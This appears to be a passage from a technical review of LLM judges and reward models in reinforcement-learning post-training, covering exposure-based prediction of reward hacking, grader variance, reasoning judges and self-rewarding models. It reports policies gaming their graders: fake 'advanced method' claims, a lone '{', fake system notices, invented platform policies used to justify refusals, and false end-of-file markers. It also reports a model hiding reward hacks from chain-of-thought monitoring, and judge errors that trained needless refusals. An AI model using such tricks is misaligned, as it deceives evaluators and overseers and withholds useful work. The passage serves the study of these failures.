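$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

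where $p$ is the pattern's share of the policy's answers and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. The result is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern collects per step at the start of training.

In the first run below, the policy wrote 256 answers per step, and 2.13% of them claimed that an advanced method had shown the answer to be correct. The judge accepted such claims 61% of the time. The exposure, or expected number of accepted claims per step, is therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, about 3.3. Each run had two main patterns, and Lyu and colleagues chose them so that one of the two factors, frequency or acceptance rate, would favour the wrong pattern.

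| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that an advanced method confirms the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 1 | Claim that the answer can be proven, without a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | Claim that the answer can be proven, without a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
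| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

A developer would have picked the wrong pattern in the first two runs by looking only at false-positive rates, and in the third by looking only at the policy's habits.

Lyu and colleagues had to create those habits, because only 19 of the 174,760 answers from their policy, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, matched any of the 14 patterns. They fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. They made three starting policies this way and gave each pattern a different rate in each, so a pattern's frequency was unrelated to how readily the judges accepted it. They recorded every exposure before training and then ran 300 steps of GRPO with an LLM judge as the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, identified the wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

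The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In five of the 12, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting frequency. The formula also worked in six further runs like those in the table, where only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples contained a pattern, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. In all six, exploitation began within the range of steps that Lyu and colleagues had predicted.

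Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate is much smaller when predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the main experiment, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure about 97% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. The 12 runs also came from only three starting policies. False-positive rates therefore still help identify dangerous flaws, but they are poor predictors of which flaw training will find first.

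Repairing a judge one flaw at a time may not achieve much. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In two others, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and it began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original run. A policy can also switch exploits during training. In the second run in the table, "Thought process:" overtook "{" before the end of training because the judge accepted it more often. Exposure at the start doesn't predict such switches.

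The results also fit the puzzle from Huang and colleagues' study. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it came from, but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. In runs on hard questions with the same starting policies, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

Without the added patterns, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. This is only limited reassurance, because Lyu and colleagues found that the time until exploitation is close to inversely proportional to exposure. If all 19 natural cases had been one pattern that the judge always accepted, the exposure would have been about 0.028, and their fitted line would predict exploitation at roughly step 11,000. This extrapolates far beyond their data, but the main DeepSeek-R1 run was about that long. Zhao and colleagues'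 policy also began to write "Thought process:" without fine-tuning designed to make it do so.

### Why hard questions are riskier

Lyu and colleagues also compared hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. With the patterns added, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions and in none of 12 on easy ones. Some patterns in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4, well above those in the table, but never spread.

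This happens because GRPO compares answers within a group. On hard questions, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions they accepted almost two-thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

The disadvantage of a rejected answer matters as well. Take a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, whatever the question:

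| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that the judge accepts | 21% | 64% |
| Advantage when the judge accepts the pattern | +1.81 | +0.70 |
| Advantage when the judge rejects the pattern | −0.48 | −1.25 |
| Average advantage of the pattern | +0.92 | −0.06 |

On the easy questions, honest answers succeed slightly more often than the trick does, so training gradually removes the trick. On the hard questions, the trick is almost three times as likely to succeed as an average answer.

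The two sets of questions also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If difficulty is the main cause, a judge's false acceptances do more damage as training progresses, because a policy learns little from questions it nearly always solves and developers move to harder ones as it improves. A judge that was good enough early in training may therefore need to become stricter later.

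### Flaws that accompany good answers

In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the patterns replaced the answer. A rubric-based reward more often has a subtler fault, in that it rewards adding something to an answer that may otherwise be good. Wang and colleagues studied this with their deliberately faulty grader, which gave a half-point bonus for one of four features: self-praise, particular words, phrases of blessing or a fixed layout. They tested each bonus separately, training Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions.

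Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, at very different times. To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and checked whether good answers contained the rewarded feature more often than bad ones. They express this as an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers.

Within each task, hacking began earlier for features with higher odds ratios. On the instruction tasks, it began at step 478 for self-praise (odds ratio 0.53), step 301 for the fixed layout (0.86) and step 116 for particular words (1.09). On medical questions, it began at step 460 for particular words (0.57), and at steps 91 and 68 for features with odds ratios of 0.91 and 1.02. If timing were unrelated to the odds ratio, the chance of seeing this pattern in both tasks would be one in 36.

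The mechanism is plausible, because a feature that often appears in good answers spreads as the policy learns to write them, even before the bonus has much influence. But the features also differed in how often the policy used them at the start, which would matter on Lyu and colleagues' account too. Wang and colleagues suspect that blessings never spread on the instruction tasks, and the fixed layout never spread on medical questions, because they were rare. Separating the two explanations would require varying a feature's frequency while keeping its link to quality the same.

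Once hacking had begun, how fast it grew depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it used the particular words every time, praised itself in 95% of cases and followed the fixed layout in only 66%. The layout was also the only feature that spread slowly.

Training with a bonus left the policies worse at their tasks than training without one:

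| Reward in training | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric and particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Rubric and self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Rubric and fixed layout | 27.3 | – |
| Rubric and blessings | – | 43.2 |

On the instruction tasks, every policy trained with a bonus ended up worse than the starting model. On medical questions, only the self-praise bonus had that effect, while the other two reduced the policy's improvement. A developer who checked the policies with another LLM judge might have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained for self-praise on instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained on the rubric alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge also rewards some of the features that the policy had learned to produce.

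### Audits before large training runs

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

Developers can look for such attempts in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but training can make that evidence less reliable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety documentation for the same model, which describes a small separate run where the training pressure also acted on the written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Once a check on the reasoning affects the reward,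 it acts as another grader, and the model can learn to satisfy it too.

An audit before training would avoid this problem, because the policy has not yet adapted to the grader. It also needs relatively few answers. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers to estimate how often their policy wrote each pattern, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs. But a pattern missing from a sample of 4,000 could still appear in 7.5 of every 10,000 answers. At that rate, it would appear about 4,000 times in a run as large as DeepSeek's, even if it never became more common.

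Starting habits may also be worse in leading models than in the small one that Lyu and colleagues used. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by going against the intent of its instructions. Every model they tested did so at a noticeable rate in most of the settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. A model that has had such training may therefore start its next run already using these tricks often enough to matter, without anyone adding them by fine-tuning.

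To test whether audits work at this scale, developers would need several large runs without added patterns. Before each run, they would sample answers from the starting policy, have people recheck the ones the grader accepts, and group the false acceptances by type. They would then record which type they expect the policy to exploit first, and when. During the run, human ratings or a hidden checker would show what the policy exploited. Exposure would have to predict this better than the false-positive rate does alone.

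The developers should also count the exploits that were not on their list. Lyu and colleagues knew all 14 patterns in advance and could write a detector for each. A model that works for hours with software tools may combine many ordinary steps into a trick that appears in no sample of its earlier answers, so the trick's exposure would look like zero. If most exploits in large runs were like this, an audit would miss them however well it ranked the rest. Developers would also have to publish the runs in which nothing went wrong, because otherwise nobody could tell how often an audit raises a false alarm.

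## Whether more accurate graders train better models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found cases where the most accurate grader didn't train the best policy. Accuracy here means static accuracy, which is how often a grader is right on a fixed set of test pairs such as JudgeBench. Developers usually choose graders by this measure.

### Accurate graders that barely separate answers

Accuracy measures how often a grader scores the better of two answers higher, regardless of the margin, but training also depends on the margin. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of a grader's scores across the answers the policy is likely to give to one question. When it is close to zero, these answers all earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to favor any of them.

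The two invented graders below score the same four answers.

| | True quality | Grader C | Grader D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| Answer 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Answer 4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.000125 | 0.05 |
| Covariance with true quality | | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

Suppose the policy is equally likely to give each answer, and the training method uses the raw scores. The first update then raises average quality in proportion to the covariance in the last row, so Grader D improves the policy 16 times as fast, despite its mistake.

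Razin and colleagues prove a general version. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether proxy or gold, is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times longer, however accurate the grader is.

GRPO gives a somewhat different result because it divides the scores by their spread within the group. Answer 4 then gets an advantage of 1.16 from either grader. After the division, a grader's usefulness depends on its correlation with true quality, which is 1 for Grader C and 0.8 for Grader D, so Grader C becomes the better training signal. But this holds only if the tiny differences between Grader C's scores are reliable. A random error of 0.02 in each score would often change Grader C's ranking of the answers but not Grader D's, and GRPO would magnify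 the error along with the signal. If Grader C rounded its scores to one decimal place, all four answers would get 0.5 and the policy would learn nothing.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the gold reward and trained five ordinary reward models on its preferences. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores while keeping their order, so it always ranked answers correctly. The other five scored the better of two answers from the policy higher only 59% to 66% of the time. But the sixth had a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and training with it raised the gold reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models.

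After one pass through the training questions, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, since it comes from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. They still expect accurate reward models to be harder to hack, which matters more in longer runs.

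A grader can also suit one policy and not another, because the variance of its scores depends on the answers the policy writes. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, the best one changed with the policy, which a single leaderboard of reward models can't show. But in best-of-n sampling, only the order of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

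### Small judges and coarse scores

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found what looks like a real example of Grader C. They trained the same policy on science questions several times, changing only the judge that applied the rubric. Most of these judges were probes. A probe feeds a language model's internal state into a small classifier, which estimates the probability that the answer meets a criterion, so the model doesn't have to write a verdict. GPT-4o supplied the labels for the probes and also scored the finished policies. In the table, F1 measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of answers, with 1 being perfect agreement.

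| Judge | F1 on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The larger probe was the most accurate judge but trained the worst policy of the five. Late in training, its scores within a group had a standard deviation of only 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.102 for the written verdicts. Xie and colleagues suggest that these nearly constant scores gave GRPO too little signal to learn from.

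That may be only half of the explanation. The 8-billion-parameter probe's average score was 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the finished policy 0.506. Grader C has small margins but ranks answers correctly, whereas this probe gave full marks to answers that GPT-4o scored at about half, so its accuracy on the fixed answers no longer applied. Xie and colleagues also measured the spread late in the run, on only eight groups. By then the policy may have learned to get full marks from the probe every time, in which case the constant scores would be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

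They trained one policy per judge and tested it on 100 questions. The 1.7-billion probe's lead over the 8-billion one is fairly convincing, but its lead over the 4-billion one could be chance. The trained policy did improve on the starting model. Members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained policy's answer 72 times and the starting model's 6 times.

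Coarse verdicts can also erase differences between answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They counted the pairs of answers in a group that tied and the groups in which every answer got the same reward. For example, if six of eight answers get 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 54%.

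Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, and policies trained on them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With gpt-oss-20b, the stronger of the two judges, policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings agreed less often with the majority verdict of three larger models in every setting tested. So the less accurate format trained better policies, probably because it separated the answers better.

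The rest of their results suggest that a judge's accuracy does help somewhat in training when the type of score stays the same. When the judge handled all criteria in one call instead of one at a time, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings and the policies did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. Judges that wrote their explanation after the verdict had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and trained the best policy in 12 of 16.

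Zhang and colleagues also used judges to improve answers without training. Picking the answer the judge ranked highest out of 4 raised scores by 7.8 points on average, and picking from 40 raised them by 17.2. A single revision based on the judge's feedback added between 1.1 and 22.8 points. These gains have the usual weakness that a larger model graded the results and no person confirmed them.

### Judges that reason before scoring

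Models that reason at length mostly judge better on tests such as JudgeBench, so they are the natural candidates for a better grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), from Meta and Yale, tested them as a source of reward for general requests that have no answer key. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained much smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores.

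The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. GRPO training then rewarded them more the closer their scores came to the gold judge's. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking the reward. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell, the same pattern of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

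Static agreement with the gold judge did not predict which of these would happen. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, times 100.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Outcome for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, trained on the gold judge's full reasoning | 89.3 | High gold scores |
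| 4 billion, trained on the gold judge's full reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8 billion, trained on much shorter reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it still hacked the reward. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges were less than a point apart in agreement, but their policies ended up at opposite extremes.

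The gold scores overstate the benefit of training with a judge that reasons like the gold judge, because the model trained from Llama 3.1 learned to get high scores by deceiving the gold judge. When the prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, the model refused, citing "platform policy". It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, a note calling the refusal correct and clearly explained, and the text of an invented policy that banned this kind of essay. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers checked 100 of the model's answers by hand and found the same strategy in all of them. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times, including adding rules aimed at this trick, but it didn't help.

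The trick also worked on a benchmark the policy had never trained for. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline, the policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its answers contained false end-of-file markers and extra requirements that the answers themselves met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and prefer the policy's answer. Policies that started from Qwen models did not score this high.

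The most likely explanation is that judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning also pick up its weaknesses. Tricks that fooled a non-reasoning judge usually didn't fool the gold judge, so the gold scores exposed them, but tricks that fooled a reasoning judge fooled the gold judge too. A person who wanted the essay would still have ranked the refusal near the bottom. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how closely a small judge can imitate a large one, including its faults, but poor evidence that reasoning judges train better models.

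### The opposite result for stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) made a similar comparison with creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It was right 79% of the time, and they used it as the gold judge. They then trained Qwen3 judges of five smaller sizes on its verdicts, with one version of each size that answers directly and one that reasons first.

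The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak. Based on the gold judge's verdicts, the policies trained with answer-only judges led by an average of 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and the end of the run, 130 points compared with 60.

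Even within one judge's training, a more accurate version could train a worse policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was right 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version trained the better policy. Larger judges did train better policies, at least among answer-only judges. With the same 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1,488 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 for an 8-billion one and 1,719 for a 14-billion one.

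The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why they disagree about reasoning.

| | gpt-oss-120b as gold judge | Qwen3-32B as gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge's method | Reasons, then scores | Gives a verdict only |
| What the reasoning judges learned from | The gold judge's reasoning and scores | The gold judge's verdicts |
| Tasks | General requests | Stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
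| Judges with the better policies by gold score | Reasoning | Answer-only, mostly |

(In online DPO, the judge compares new pairs of answers that the policy writes during training.)

In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold judge did best. The reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' study were not trained on any reasoning by a gold judge. The most similar judges in the Meta and Yale study learned to reason by training on scores alone, and policies trained with them also hacked the reward, so the two studies broadly agree on the one design they both tried. The length of training may also matter, since the gold scores in the Meta and Yale study rose sharply only after step 700, but a step of GRPO is hard to compare with a step of online DPO.

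Some direct evidence suggests that the answer-only advantage depends on the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stories from two of the eight matched settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), whereas the gold ratings for the same two settings imply about 75%. In one of these settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories had the same opening line, which few readers would want. Testing whether resemblance to the gold judge decides the ranking would require pairing each kind of gold judge with each kind of small judge and having people read the results.

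### What a policy takes from its grader

Factual questions allow a cleaner test because researchers can check every answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer short questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not. "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering raised the expected score only when the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

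Yue and Vance tested what a grader's knowledge adds by comparing each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. The rule samples 32 answers to each new question and abstains on the questions where the samples agree least. It abstains as often as the trained policy does. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average, and policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it. Training with graders that knew the answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a grader that knew none.

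Wrong verdicts on single answers didn't spread to new questions either. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance. A policy can memorise what the grader rewarded for one question, but this doesn't help it with an unrelated question that wasn't in its training.

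A grader's low confidence on a whole kind of question does carry over to the policy it trains. At their default settings, the small judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers that it gave a probability above 0.98 of being correct. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

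This judge rejected 11 of Llama 3.1's 12 correct answers to training questions about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, though it had answered all of them correctly before. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so the training had not erased this knowledge.

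The refusals are unsurprising because "I don't know" earns 0.5, while answering earns 0.08 on average if a grader accepts one such answer in 12. But there were more refusals than the rewards justified. Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 that mattered.

| Verdicts on the 12 correct answers | New former capitals that Llama refused |
|---|---|
| None rejected | 31% |
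| 4 rejected | 85% |
| 8 rejected | 91% |
| All 12 rejected | 97% |

With four rejected, answering these questions still earned 0.67 on average, more than refusing did. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the same 12 verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Twelve questions are 1.6% of the 750 in training, so two graders whose accuracy differs by that little can train policies that behave very differently on a whole category of questions.

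Using a jury instead of a single judge did not prevent these errors in Yue and Vance's test. They took the majority vote of five judges, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single member did. At the same strictness, the jury still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two models refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals. The judges came from different companies but often made the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

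One alternative uses no judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the model before training it. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key; otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average over three sets of questions and both models, policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. They refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former capitals.

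The method failed in one of the six combinations, where the policy ended up 3.4 points behind. The model was overconfident there and was usually wrong even when 28 of its 32 samples agreed. Raising the threshold from 20 to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers. Better-informed graders also still trained better policies. Those trained by Sonnet scored 2.0 points above the majority-answer policies, and those trained by a small judge that could see the reference answer scored 3.1 points above them.

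Facts are an extreme case, because knowing one country's capital doesn't help a model name another's. In mathematics, a correct verdict can reinforce a method that works on new problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model with a judge that never saw the reference answers, and the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, so an independent test would be useful.

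Their comparison with an ordinary judge gives less support to the idea that a more accurate judge trains a better model. Their judge ranked the policy's answers better than an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model, and its probabilities were about twice as close to the truth. Yet the policy trained with the ordinary judge reached 75.5%, and the difference between the two policies was small enough to be noise. In 57% of the training groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, and in those groups a better ranking made almost no difference.

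### Measuring a grader on the policy's own answers

A more useful figure than static accuracy would come from the groups of answers that the policy writes during training. For a group of $G$ answers, let $A_i$ be the advantage that GRPO would give answer $i$ based on the grader's scores, and $q_i$ a human rater's score for the same answer. The grader's usefulness for that group is

$$U = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, q_i$$

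In the simplest case, where the policy is equally likely to give each answer, an update raises average quality in proportion to $U$. In the example with four answers, $U$ is 0.19 for Grader C and 0.15 for Grader D. $U$ is zero if all the scores are the same, and about zero on average if the differences between scores are noise. It is negative if the update would make the policy worse.

Developers should also calculate $U$ separately for each kind of question, as the former capitals show. Suppose that six of eight answers name the right capital and two say "I don't know", and the grader rejects the six and accepts the two. Correct answers get an advantage of −0.54 and refusals one of +1.62. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a refusal 0.5, $U$ is −0.20. A dozen such groups would barely change an average over 750 questions. Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and abstention didn't reveal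 the problem either.

One person could rate 50 groups of eight answers in less than seven hours, at a minute per answer. The same ratings would show whether the grader's average score is higher than the human average, as it probably was for the 8-billion probe. People or an answer key must supply $q_i$ for at least part of the sample. If gpt-oss-120b had supplied the scores instead, $U$ could have been positive while the policy learned to refuse ordinary requests.

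Nobody has tested whether $U$ predicts the final result better than static accuracy. The closest evidence comes from Razin and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.94 for variance and accuracy combined, over a single pass through the training questions. $U$ also describes only one update at a time, so developers would need new ratings throughout the run. For example, a check at step 100 would probably have missed the invented policies, because the gold scores rose sharply only after step 700.

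## Whether a model can grade its own work

Yue and Vance could replace the judge with the model's own most common answer because their questions had short factual answers that a program can count. A model grading its own essay or advice has to read and assess the text. This self-critique removes both the outside grader and the human rater.

The case for letting a model grade its own work is that spotting a fault can be easier than avoiding it. A reader can notice that a summary omits the main point without being able to write a good summary. But this doesn't hold for every task. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o was better at judging answers to mathematics problems than at solving them, while the reverse was true for coding.

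Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, add that a self-grader can improve during training. Developers usually freeze a reward model before they train a policy on its scores, so the grader doesn't change as the policy improves. If the policy is also the grader, training that makes it better at following instructions may make it better at judging too.

### Critique and revision

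Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model that they had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They then had it correct itself:

1. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful answer.
2. It receives an instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer, based on one of 16 written principles picked at random, and writes a critique.
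3. It receives an instruction to remove the harmful content, and writes a revision.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.

In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then writes a critique, noting that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and a revised answer that advises against hacking. Bai and colleagues applied this procedure to 182,831 requests and fine-tuned a language model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

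The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. A reward model trained on human labels gave each later revision a higher score for harmlessness but a lower one for helpfulness.

The critiques may not have contributed much. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and had models rewrite their answers directly, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models did about as well as they had with critiques. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The instruction to remove harmful content probably accounts for most of the improvement. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites a similar 2025 finding that prompting a model again can account for gains credited to critique.

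Crowdworkers rated the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They rated it less harmful than the human-label model only after a second stage of training, which used AI preference labels. This comparison somewhat favoured the AI labels, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. Too much second-stage training also made the model add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

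### Models that reward themselves

Yuan and colleagues built a training loop in which a model grades its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. To get the grading examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the results that matched the human ranking.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless they tied. The developers trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and the improved model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

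| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings, by pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of answers (first column = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

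Training on grading examples, which depended on human rankings, raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding then made it a slightly better judge, adding only 3 points without new human labels.

It's less clear that the answers improved. The win rate doubled, but the answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 is known to favour long answers on this benchmark. Scores fell on three tests with fixed answers, though Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts had little to do with such tests.

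The researchers also compared the model's answers to 50 prompts with a baseline's, without knowing which was which, and the model's lead grew with each round. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers did the rating themselves, the margin of error with 50 prompts is up to 14 percentage points, and people like long answers too.

Later methods train the judge more directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading and learns from the result. The method's developers worried that a judge that stops improving would make reward hacking more likely. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole answers.

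Grading the grader still adds no information from outside the model. The theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a reward that makes the consequence easy to calculate, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer. Suppose training maximises this reward minus a penalty of weight 1 for drifting from the previous round's model. The best new policy is then

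$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^2$$

If a question has only two possible answers, the probability of the right one changes as follows:

| | Model starts out favouring the right answer | Model starts out favouring the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| Round 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Round 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Round 3 | 96% | 4% |

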